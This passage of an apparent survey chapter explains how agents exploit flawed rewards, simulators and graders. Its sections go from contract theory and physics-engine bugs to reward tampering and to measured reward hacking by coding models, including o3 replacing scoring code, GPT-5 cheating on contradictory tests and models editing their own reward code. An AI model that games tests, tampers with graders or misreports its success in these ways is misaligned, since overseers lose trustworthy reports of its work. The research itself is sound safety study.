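Carroll's theorem limits the principal's loss, but it doesn't show that the agent takes any particular action. In the worst case above, the guarantee holds even though the agent abandons the action the principal intended. Proving dominance would require checking that every unlisted action passes the test for an added action, which nobody can do.

For an artificial agent, the bound can be much tighter, because rewarding it doesn't use up any of the output. If the reward is K times the output, the reasoning in the first two steps shows that the expected output is at least 90 − 10/K, which is 80 when K is 1 and 89.9 when K is 100. With a large enough K, the agent's dislike of effort hardly matters, and no unlisted action can make the expected output noticeably worse than it would be under the known action.

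The guarantee therefore depends entirely on measuring output correctly. Carroll assumes that the principal sees the true output and cares about nothing else. If an unlisted action could make a sensor read 300 while producing nothing, an agent with a one-third share would collect 100 and the principal would lose 100. Raising K would only make the false reading more attractive.

Private benefits also weaken the guarantee. If an unlisted action might give the agent a private benefit of 5, the agent might accept an expected payment of 15 instead of 20, and the guarantee at a one-third share falls from 40 to 30. If such benefits could reach 80, the whole surplus from the known action, no contract guarantees the principal anything. Carroll therefore warns against using the model where the agent might steal the output.

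### When the participants don't know what they are missing

Carroll's principal can't name the unlisted actions but does allow for them. People often fail to allow for possibilities they haven't thought of. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) distinguishes this unawareness from a lack of information with the example of a builder who says there may or may not be an unexploded wartime bomb near a railway station. The statement rules nothing out, so it carries no information, but a buyer who had never considered bombs can now ask how much finding one would cost them.

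An ordinary second-price auction gives bidders no reason to share such ideas. In Pram and Schipper's example, the first bidder values an item at 2. The second values it at 1, but would value it at 3 after learning of a possibility that only the first bidder has thought of. If both bid what they believe the item is worth, the first bidder wins, pays 1 and gains 1. If the first bidder mentions the possibility, the second bids 3 and wins, and the first gains nothing. Honest bidding is still each bidder's best strategy given what it has thought of, but the item goes to the first bidder even though the second would value it more if it knew of the possibility.

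Their mechanism adds rounds of communication before the final decision. Each participant submits a description of its costs or values. A mediator combines all the considerations mentioned and announces them to everybody. The participants then fill in the missing items without changing their earlier figures, and the process stops when nobody has anything to add.

For example, one contractor prices a project at 23 for item a and 41 for item b, a total of 64. Another prices it at 38 for item b and 29 for item c, a total of 67. The first has overlooked item c, and the second has overlooked item a. After the announcement, they add 16 and 19 respectively for the items they missed, so the totals become 80 and 86. If the buyer values the project at 100, the first contractor should build it.

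Payments then follow the VCG pattern, with an extra term for raising awareness. A participant receives an extra payment if it is the first to mention everything on the final list and nobody else does so in the same round. This payment covers the most it could lose by speaking up, and the others share the cost equally. In the auction example, the payment must be at least 1. In the building example, nobody receives it, because neither contractor had thought of all three items.

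The main theorem of *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) is that honest and complete reporting is best at every stage, whatever the others do, as far as the participant can foresee at that stage. The outcome is efficient given everything the participants have thought of between them, and the process needs at most three rounds. One version of the mechanism never runs a deficit, but in the building example it collects 80 from the buyer and pays the contractor nothing. For procurement, Pram and Schipper therefore propose a version in which the buyer pays the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid, which is 86 in this example.

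The proof relies on the same asymmetry as Bergemann and colleagues' order of types. A participant can withhold an idea it has, but it can't report one it doesn't have. In the model, participants may be unaware of some possibilities, and the designer may be unaware of them too. A possibility that none of them has thought of stays off the list.

A similar reward might persuade an agent to disclose an action the designer hasn't listed. The cleaning robot rewarded for removing dirt could gain 4.26 by repeatedly spilling it. If the designer would block spilling after learning of it, the robot would need a reward of at least 4.26 to disclose it. This works only if the agent can describe an action before taking it.

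### An agent that hasn't found all its actions

Sometimes the agent itself doesn't know what it can do. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) models a decision-maker that starts out aware of only some of the actions in its MDP and has a special "explore" action that may reveal a new one. The probability of success depends on how many useful actions remain undiscovered and how many attempts have failed since the last discovery.

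Whether an agent that starts out unaware of some actions can learn to behave almost optimally in the full MDP depends on how likely it is to discover them. Suppose one useful action remains, and add up the probabilities of finding it on the first attempt, the second, and so on, each time assuming that the earlier attempts failed. A learning algorithm can succeed with a probability as close to 1 as desired if and only if this sum is infinite. Learning takes polynomial time exactly when the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts.

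If attempt t succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1), the success probabilities have an infinite sum, and the chance that the agent still hasn't found the action after n attempts is 1/(n + 1), which falls towards zero. If the probability is instead 1/(t + 1)², the sum is finite, and the agent has a 50% chance of never finding the action.

Halpern and colleagues treat discovery as a success, but for a reward designer, a newly discovered action may invalidate the proof. Until a robot discovers how to tip out its dustbin, it behaves as a proof over the known actions predicts. In the first of the two cases, a robot tested for nine exploratory attempts has a one in ten chance of not finding the action. After 999 attempts in use, all but one robot in a thousand would have found it.

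## How errors in simulated physics reverse the ranking of behaviours

A robot that learns by trial and error falls over thousands of times, so engineers usually train it in a simulator, a program that computes how bodies move and collide. The simulator is a transition model, and it is always slightly wrong. If the designer scores the agent in the simulator, a bug is part of the agent's environment, and a policy that exploits the bug really does have the highest return. But if the goal is to control a real robot, the same policy may have the highest return in the simulator and fail outside it.

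### Bugs that are real opportunities

In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim by keeping and varying the best swimmers. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues, some of them learned to twitch small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the water at impossible speeds. The simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. For a limb that swings like a weight on a spring, each step multiplies the limb's energy by 1 + (ωh)², where h is the step length in seconds and ω is the rate of swinging in radians per second. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a limb swinging at a rate of 1 gains 0.01% per step, and one swinging at a rate of 50 gains 25%. Sims had assumed that movement can't create energy, which was nearly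 true in the simulator for the slow movements he had in mind. When he evolved creatures to jump, they exploited a bug in the collision code that threw them into the air. In an experiment by other researchers, simulated creatures gained energy from a corrective force in the physics code and vibrated their way across the ground.

The best-known later case is a game of hide-and-seek between two teams of agents, which Baker and colleagues built in the physics engine MuJoCo and described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). The reward depended only on whether the seekers found the hiders, not on what either team did with the boxes, ramps and walls. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists the behaviours that surprised the researchers. In early versions the floor had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. Once the researchers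 enclosed the floor, the hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent them through the wall and out of the game. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The researchers had assumed that walls are solid and that an agent must stand on the ground to push itself along, but in the simulator an agent could apply a force to itself wherever it stood.

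Much more capable optimisers still exploit errors in simulated physics. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) had a language model write programs that arrange solar panels in a box above a roof, and scored each arrangement by the energy it would collect in a day. The best early designs scored about four times as high as a flat panel, with panels hanging unsupported in the air. The simulator computed light and shadow but not weight, so it scored every arrangement as if it could stand up. A coding agent added a check that every panel connects to the ground. The search then produced stacks of slivers less than a millimetre thick. The ray-tracing code missed obstacles that small, so the simulator could count the same sunlight for several panels. After the researchers fixed that too, the best design beat an earlier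 human design with the same panel area by 2.9%.

Errors can also lower the return of the intended behaviour. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) describes a simulated robot that placed a can correctly in a basket. The physics engine, PhysX, calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall, although the two weren't touching. It removed the overlap in a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, and the benchmark recorded a failure. Of 22 failures by the benchmark's own scripted demonstration, 16 involved an ejection like this. The cause was a numerical threshold that made the engine mishandle very small surfaces. With a smaller threshold, one robot model succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts at five container tasks, up from 89.

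The repair also changed which of the five models came first. The original engine ranked HyVLA first, while the repaired engine ranked the models in the same order as tests on a real robot. The differences near the top are within sampling noise, so this is weak evidence about the models. But a designer who trained an agent on this benchmark's success check would have rewarded it for keeping cans away from thin walls.

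### Winning in the simulator and losing outside

Many simulators are now neural networks trained on recordings, and these networks are often called world models. Dharna and colleagues retell an early example, in which Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to predict what happens next in the video game *Doom*, then trained an agent entirely inside the network's predictions. The agent scored well by moving in a way that stopped the monsters from shooting fireballs, which does not work in the real game. The agent also received the network's internal variables as input, which made it easier to find movements that caused wrong predictions.

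Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, studied the same failure in a four-legged robot, the ANYmal D. Singh trained policies inside several learned simulators and then ran them in a separate, hand-built physics model. Policies from three simulators that Singh had rebuilt from recorded data had predicted returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, and fell over in every test episode. A policy from the simulator that the original developers had released had a predicted return of only 2.07, and fell in 10% of episodes. The recording explains much of this. It holds 10,000 rows of flawless walking without a single fall, so the rebuilt simulators almost never predicted one. (Singh did not use a real robot, so the test compares one simulator with another.)

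*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formally defines this failure. For a given reward and policy set, two transition models are exploitable if some policy has a higher return than another under the first model but a lower return under the second. This is Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable, except that the dynamics differ and the reward stays fixed.

Suppose a robot starts in a sloping hallway and rolls into a room on the left or right. There it uses either a brush, which earns 3, or a mop, which earns 0, and the run ends. The probability that it rolls left is 2/3 in the simulator but 1/3 in the real building. Let x be the probability that it uses the brush if it enters the left room, and y the same probability for the right room. Without discounting, the expected return is 2x + y in the simulator and x + 2y in the building.

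| Policy | x | y | Return in the simulator | Return in the building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.97 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| B | 0.98 | 1 | 2.96 | 2.98 |

Policy A is better in the simulator and policy B is better in the building, so the two transition models are exploitable.

### Why the proof for rewards does not carry over

Skalse and colleagues' theorem about rewards relies on return being linear in the reward, but return is not linear in the transition probabilities. If the cleaning robot tries at every step and each attempt succeeds with probability q, its return is q/(0.1 + 0.9q), so halving q from 1 to 0.5 lowers the return only from 1 to about 0.91. The proof about finite policy sets also depends on moving gradually from a reward function to its negative, which always exists because rewards can take any value. A transition model has no negative because probabilities can't be less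 than zero.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore uses a different argument, based on small changes to a policy's action probabilities.

1. At any policy that leaves every action some probability, each model's return has a gradient, the direction of change that raises that return fastest. In the hallway the gradients are (2, 1) for the simulator and (1, 2) for the building.
2. If the gradients point in different directions, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. In the hallway, raising x by 0.02 and lowering y by 0.03 adds 0.01 in the simulator and subtracts 0.04 in the building. That is the step from policy B to policy A.
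3. The policies before and after this change are a reversed pair, so the models are exploitable.
4. The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way wherever neither is zero. Return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and such functions are rigid enough that agreement in a small region extends to all policies. The two models then rank every pair of policies alike.

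If a policy set contains an open set, any two transition models are exploitable unless all its policies have the same ranking under both models or the same return under one of them. As with rewards, this also holds for sets of near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

The theorem guarantees only that some pair of policies is reversed, so the best policy can stay the same. In the hallway, always using the brush returns 3 under both models and is the best policy in each. Persistent cleaning is likewise optimal for any success probability q, including a wrong value used by a simulator. A policy that dominates over a class of dynamics is optimal under every simulator in that class, even if the simulator misranks the policies below it.

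For finite policy sets, the paper found no counterpart to the guarantee for rewards, under which a harmless imperfect proxy always exists. Its counterexample has three policies, which every possible transition model ranks in the same order. The guarantee fails because it requires a harmless model with a different ranking, but since no such ranking is possible, no model can mislead the designer either. More generally, if no two policies in a finite set have equal returns, a simulator with small enough errors ranks them all correctly. How small the errors must be depends on the gaps between the returns and on how far ahead the agent plans.

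### The safe horizon

A designer may not mind small reversals. Two models are ε-exploitable if some policy is better than another by more than ε under one model and worse by more than ε under the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works out how far ahead an agent can plan before reversals of this size become possible.

Let δ be the largest difference between the two models' next-state probabilities, over every state and action. If the robot's brush slips with probability 0.03 in the simulator and 0.04 in reality, and nothing else differs, δ is 0.01. (The exact measure is the total variation distance, the most by which the two models can disagree about the probability of any set of next states.) The planning horizon h is 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, reversals larger than ε are impossible as long as h is at most

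H(ε, δ) = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The proof is short.

1. A result by Lobel and Parr (2024) shows that no policy's return can differ between the two models by more than B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).
2. Suppose the simulator favours policy A over policy B by more than ε, and the world favours B over A by more than ε.
3. Add the two gaps and regroup the terms. The amount by which the simulator overrates A, plus the amount by which it underrates B, is more than 2ε.
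4. Each of those amounts is at most B, the bound from the first step, so that bound must be larger than ε.
5. If the bound is ε or less, no such reversal exists. Setting it equal to ε and solving for h gives the formula.

With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A maximum error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. Reducing the maximum error by a factor of 100 therefore makes the safe horizon only about nine times longer.

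The bound is exact in the worst case. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it falls and nothing afterwards, and it can use either of two gaits. In the simulator, the first gait never falls and the second falls with probability 0.01 per step. In the world, the first falls with probability 0.01 per step and the second never falls. At an effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) of 11, a gait that never falls has a discounted return of 11 and the other has 10, so the first gait is better by 1 in the simulator and worse by 1 in the world. At an effective horizon of 101, the returns are 101 and 50.5, so the same error in the fall probabilities makes the first gait better by 50.5 in the simulator and worse by 50.5 in the world.

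The bound is pessimistic partly because the tolerance stays at 1 while the possible return grows with the horizon. If the designer tolerates reversals of up to a tenth of the largest possible return, the same bound allows a horizon of about 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and about 1,112 for an error of 0.0001.

The bound also shows how accurate a simulator must be for a given margin to guarantee that the intended policy stays ranked first. With a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the maximum error must be below about 0.00056.

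Real simulators rarely come close to this, because δ is a maximum over all states and actions. A single transition that the simulator gets completely wrong, such as a ramp passing through a wall, sets δ to 1 and cuts the safe horizon to two steps at a tolerance of 1, even if no sensible policy goes near that wall. The measure also ignores how far apart two states are. If a simulator predicts one exact position for a foot and the foot lands a millimetre away, δ is again 1, although an engineer would call that simulator excellent. The theorem applies to worlds with finitely many states, and for a legged robot it is more useful for explaining how errors grow than for computing a safe horizon.

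### How well simulators rank policies in practice

Several recent tests compare rankings in simulation with rankings on real robots. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, picking up a cup, the real success rates were 40% and 35%, while the simulated ones were 37.5% and 73.75%. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared five robot models and found a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.60. If there were no ties, the simulator put two of the ten pairs in the wrong order.

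Researchers also measure the size of such mistakes, usually with the mean maximum rank violation, which *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains. For each policy, this score takes the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all the policies. The score for the five models was 0.064, so the worst mistake for each model involved, on average, a real difference of about six percentage points. The cup comparison would score only 0.05, because the score doesn't include the size of the wrong policy's lead in simulation.

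Learned simulators can do better still. *RoboWorld* (2026) ranked eight policies almost exactly as a real-world leaderboard did (rank correlation 0.970), and *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports an accurate ranking of eight variants of one policy. These results are compatible with the theorem, since eight policies are a finite set. They are also little evidence about training, because an agent trained inside a simulator moves towards whatever the simulator overrates, whereas ready-made policies encounter its errors more or less by accident.

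Learned simulators tend to overrate actions that fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot demonstrations, ran the altered versions to find out which failed, and had world models predict the results. On one set of tasks, a model trained further on its official data predicted success for 80% of the failures. In *A Case of Mistaken Identity*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a world model called Prophet showed the robot's arm moving as commanded but often showed the object ending up where a different action would have put it. Prophet's scores for candidate actions had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with the results in a physics simulator.

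Better average predictions don't necessarily correct the ranking. Singh further trained 18 copies of the released ANYmal simulator on data from the physics model used for testing. All 18 predicted that physics more accurately than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, yet policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. Singh had measured accuracy on recordings of good walking, but a policy in training also reaches states that the recordings don't contain.

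### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most common remedy is to randomise the simulator by varying friction, mass and similar quantities during training, so that a policy has to do well on average across many versions. Without randomisation, a policy can fail on a real robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a reward that a language model wrote and refined in simulation alone, without randomisation or an instruction about safety. On a real four-legged robot, the resulting policy produced a forward speed of 0.0 metres per second.

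Randomisation covers only the quantities somebody thought to vary. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) took policies trained with ordinary randomisation and tested them on a simulated humanoid whose joints had a stiffness missing from the training simulator. Two of the policies collapsed completely and another had a speed of 0.00 metres per second. The paper's alternative disturbs the joint torques directly, so nobody has to list the physical causes of error in advance. Policies trained this way worked on a real humanoid without further training. *PolySim* (2025) trains in several physics engines at once, which reduces the total reward from an exploit that works in only one of them.

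With wider variation, a policy that works on every version of the floor may be slower on the real one. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) argues that efforts to match the real world can make it harder to learn good behaviour at all.

A robust MDP replaces the single simulator with a set of transition models, and solving it means finding the policy with the best worst-case return across the set. If the set includes the real dynamics, the policy's real return is at least that worst-case value. This protects against disaster but doesn't prove that the chosen policy is the intended one. If the set leaves out the real dynamics, as with the stiff joints, the guarantee no longer holds.

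Other methods penalise the agent for entering states that the simulator models poorly. The 2020 method MOReL treats highly uncertain transitions as leading to a state the agent can never leave, and has a proven bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best. A follow-up to the ANYmal simulator trains five predictors and subtracts their disagreement from the reward. Singh found that this disagreement indicated well where errors were larger, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but greatly understated their size. A range that should have contained 68% of outcomes contained 4.6%.

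The penalty also changes the reward, so it can create a new wrong optimum. If walking earns 0.5 per step and the penalty is 0.8, each further step lowers the total reward by 0.3, and the best policy ends the run immediately. Something like this happened in one of Singh's simulators, where practice runs shrank from 228 steps to 1. Singh attributes part of the trouble in these simulators to mistakes in building them. *ConCent* (2026) instead keeps training close to the sequence of contacts seen in a real demonstration, so the policy can't gain reward from unrealistic ones.

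Repairing the simulator has produced some of the clearest gains. Xu and colleagues trained world models on actions that had failed when they ran them. On a real robot arm, the share of failures that the model depicted as successes fell from 90% to 33%. In simulation, the repaired model was better at telling failures from successes, but it also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful runs, up from 31%. Zhou, Li and colleagues corrected Prophet's handling of actions, which raised its rank correlation from 0.06 to 0.36. Policies trained in the repaired model succeeded in 76.5% of trials on a real robot, compared with 46.0% before. A correlation of 0.36 is still low, so a simulator can misrank many actions and be useful for training.

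Designers can also test a simulator by running a trusted policy inside it. Across Singh's simulators, two versions of this test had rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.79 with how well the policies trained in them walked. Ranking the simulators by prediction error eight steps ahead instead put them partly in reverse order. However, all the simulators were variants of one original, and a team building its first robot has no trusted policy to run.

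The remaining check is to run the new policy on hardware. For each of two tasks, *HuGo* (2026) took the three policies with the highest simulated success and ran each one 15 times on a humanoid robot. Some succeeded less often than in simulation, mainly because the real robot followed slow movement commands less reliably and its contacts differed from the simulated ones. Even if a policy succeeded in all 15 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 18% at the usual 95% confidence level. Further training in the simulator produces a different policy, which needs its own trials.

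## When the agent can affect how its reward is computed

Formally, a robot's reward function takes the true state of the room and returns a number. In practice, whether the robot learns in a simulator or a real building, that number comes from a grader, such as a dirt sensor, a test suite or another model. As *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out, the grader is a physical system and a modifiable part of the world, so the agent may be able to change it.

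Suppose the cleaning robot receives a reward of 1 for every step on which its dirt sensor reads clean, and a one-time penalty of 0.2 for the effort of cleaning. Cleaning at once gives a return of 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. Throwing a cloth over the sensor carries no penalty and makes it always read clean, so covering it gives a return of 10, even though the room stays dirty.

Rewarding the robot for a clean room instead of for removed dirt stopped it from spilling dirt, but it doesn't help here because the reward depends on the sensor's reading, not on the actual state of the room. The intended policy also earns less than the maximum reward, so the argument that no added action can increase the reward does not apply.

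Making the sensor harder to cover may not be enough. If covering it carries a penalty of 0.25, covering returns 9.75, which is 0.05 less than cleaning. But if the room gets dirty again every ten steps, the robot incurs a penalty of 0.2 each time it cleans, and the return from cleaning falls to about 9.69. The robot only has to cover the sensor once, so covering still returns 9.75, which is now more than cleaning.

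### Corrupted reward channels

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this situation by adding a corruption function to an MDP. The function takes the state and the true reward and returns the reward the agent observes. In most states the two rewards are equal, but in the state "dirty room, covered sensor", the function turns a 0 into a 1. Unlike random noise, this error does not average out, because the sensor is wrong every time the robot is in that state.

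An agent designed to maximise true reward might try to work out which reward readings to distrust. Everitt and colleagues measure its success by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew everything about the environment. They prove a "no free lunch" theorem that if the true reward and the corruption could be anything, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

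1. Take any environment with true rewards between 0 and 1. Build a mirror image of it by replacing every true reward r with 1 − r, and adjust the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same.
2. The agent observes the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both.
3. Its true rewards in the two environments add up to exactly 1 per step. Whatever it gains in one, it loses in the other.

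In the robot's original environment, a clean room is worth 1 per step. In the mirror image, a dirty room is worth 1 per step, and the high reading in the clean room is false. Over ten steps, ignoring any penalty for cleaning, a robot that cleans gets 10 in the original and 0 in the mirror image, while a robot that covers the sensor gets the reverse. A robot that chooses between the two by tossing a fair coin averages 5 in each environment, and no robot can average more than 5 in both.

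No designer believes that every kind of corruption is possible, so the theorem is mainly a reason to state which kinds are. Everitt and colleagues then assume that some states are known to be safe, that only a few of the others are corrupt, and that the agent can move freely and never gets trapped. Even so, they construct environments in which an agent that maximises its expected true reward loses almost all the reward available. With ten states that might be corrupt, two of which are, it can lose 0.9 per step in the long run. This happens because the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing ever contradicts a false high reading.

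The result changes if the agent can learn about one state's reward while in another state, for instance from a person who evaluates situations that the agent describes or has been in before. Suppose at most q states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from one state known not to be corrupt or from more than 2q states. At most q of those observations are wrong, so the majority is right. If only one state can be corrupt, observing from three states is enough.

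They also study an agent that picks at random among the states with a high observed reward. If 100 states qualify and two of them are corrupt, it picks a corrupt one 2% of the time. This limits the damage, but such an agent no longer maximises reward, so we can learn little about it from a proof about what maximises reward.

### Changing the program and changing its inputs

The robot could also rewrite the program that turns sensor readings into rewards so that it always returns 1. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats this separately from covering the sensor, because different designs prevent each.

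A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from one of the agent's actions, through that variable, to its reward. Such a chain does not guarantee that the incentive exists.

One way to protect the program is to use a design that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for self-modifying agents. The agent predicts the future that each plan leads to, then scores that future with its current reward function, even if the plan would replace that function. Suppose the robot considers rewriting the program and leaving the dirt. The current program gives 0 for every dirty reading, so this plan scores 0, while cleaning scores 9.8.

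The agent's reward function may still change between steps, and its behaviour depends on whether it plans for this. In the paper's example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial program rewards rocks, and the user corrects it if the agent passes by. A standard agent alters the program so that both earn reward, then collects both. An agent that uses its present reward function and foresees the effect of a correction avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if its present function would govern all its future actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

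For an agent of that last type, Everitt and colleagues prove that there is no incentive to influence the program, given two assumptions. The program must affect the world only through the agent's own actions, which fails if, say, other people read the program and treat the agent differently because of it. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on the program's later settings. One fixed function then scores every plan, so the designer's original dominance proof applies again. But the result covers only agents built to plan in this way. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high recorded reward, which can include rewriting the program to record high rewards.

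The design doesn't deter the agent from covering the sensor with a cloth, because the present program gives 1 for every clean reading and a future with a covered sensor still scores 10. One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that gives reward only for following that policy, but Everitt and colleagues concede that programming the policy directly would usually be easier.

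Another remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the room. A robot that has covered its sensor still expects to see dirt if it removes the cloth, so it believes the room is dirty and earns 0. The reward program has to read those beliefs correctly, which is difficult when they are numbers inside a neural network. The robot's observations must also reveal the dirt at least sometimes.

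### Agents that passed the tests without doing the task

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models that write software. These agents edit files and run commands, and a grader then tests the result. In 2024, Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks where they could game the reward in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery. When a final task let the models edit their own reward code, some did, although their training had not included this.

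METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 on programming and research tasks and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In some runs o3 found the grader's reference answer, and in others it replaced the code that assigned the score. It did something like this in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks. On a second collection the rate was more than 43 times higher, and on one task it happened in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher on the second collection because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, though those tasks may also have been harder.

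Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. METR found the cases by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the runs. Each method missed cases that the other caught, so the true rates may be higher.

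Cheating is easier to count when honest success is impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, one altered test requires a function that recognises primes to reject the number 7. Agents were told to follow the instructions over the tests, so every pass counted as cheating. On tasks from large software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected result was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong result, it cheated 2.9% of the time.

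In these tasks the intended behaviour earns nothing, so any cheat that works beats it by the full reward. On short problems with contradictory tests, telling GPT-5 to stop and report faulty tests cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the large projects, stricter wording only cut it from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent end the task there by flagging it for a human lowered the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

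Agents also take shortcuts when they could do the task honestly, though less often. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as finding the answers in a file meant for the grader or inventing results for a step the grader did not check. The exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but learned mainly from examples afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning contributes to exploits, although the two models' later training differed in other ways too.

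Thaman also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied Anthropic's production training and found that a model that learned to exploit its graders later behaved deceptively in some unrelated tests.

More recent benchmarks hide the grader. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gave 14 models long engineering tasks and found attempts to raise the score without doing the work in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. No attempt to tamper with the grader succeeded. Eight attempts earned some reward by other means, and the researchers set those scores to zero.

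In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested agents in an environment where they could not find the real solution, because they had no network access and the project's history contained no trace of it. On 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, nearly every model still searched for the solution, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui chose tasks that were likely to provoke this, and some of the searches counted may have been innocent. But searching could not increase the models' reward in that environment, so reward maximisation does not explain it. Gui attributes the habit to training environments that did leak answers.

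### Wrong answers that the checker accepts

If a grader makes mistakes, an agent can get reward for wrong answers without tampering with it. Developers now train many language models with verifiable rewards, where an automatic checker compares each answer with a known solution or runs tests on it, and gives 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) divides the answers into correct ones, hacked ones (wrong but accepted) and rejected ones, and assumes that the checker accepts every correct answer.

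Correct answers and hacked answers, meaning wrong answers that the checker accepts, both earn 1. A policy that always answers correctly therefore ties with one that always hacks, and the reward doesn't determine which of them training will produce. Reward can also rise while the share of correct answers falls. Suppose the checker accepts 60% of answers and half of those are hacked, so 30% of all answers are correct. If acceptance rises to 80% and the hacked share of accepted answers rises to 70%, only 24% of all answers are correct.

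Moya and colleagues identify two effects that determine whether the share of hacked answers grows. First, hacked answers influence training in proportion to how common they already are among accepted answers. The second effect depends on the features that answers share. If correct and hacked answers both end with the right digits and rejected ones don't, training that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour hacked answers even more.

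In the simplest case, the model has one answer of each kind and a separate adjustable score for each answer. If q is the hacked share, the two effects contribute 2q and −1, so the hacked share grows when q is above one half and shrinks when q is below it.

One experiment tested the theory on a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which the last two digits were right and others were wrong, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the check. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from examples of which 30% were correct, 30% hacked and 40% rejected. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct.

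The training record contains the prompts, the answers and the checker's verdicts, and it would be identical if every accepted answer were correct. Moya and colleagues use this to prove that no monitor can detect hacked answers from the record alone, and that no automatic correction based on the record can guarantee fewer hacked answers without losing correct ones. The proof closely resembles the mirror-image argument for corrupted rewards. The result applies only to a monitor with no independent knowledge of the subject, because anyone who can do the digit task would notice the errors by reading the answers.

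Audits supply that knowledge. Moya and colleagues revealed whether some accepted answers were actually correct and adjusted training to make the audited hacks less likely. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the answers to test prompts were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Their guarantee requires the audits to cover every hack the model might produce. Auditing a quarter may have been enough here because the hacks all relied on one simple trick.

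### Proof checkers as graders

If a proof checker such as Lean is sound, it accepts only valid proofs, so an agent that can only submit text has to produce a valid proof to earn the reward. Among such agents, one that proves every statement it is given earns the maximum, and one that sometimes fails earns less. A test suite can accept an incorrect program because it tries the program on a limited number of inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them.

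However, the formal statement may not match what the designer meant. Suppose the designer wants a proof that the robot never drives into a wall, but mistakenly restricts the formal statement to rooms of negative width. No such room exists, so the statement is trivially true, and a one-line proof earns the full reward. Ordinary conventions can also cause mistakes. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, which can make a difficult problem easy or a true claim false.

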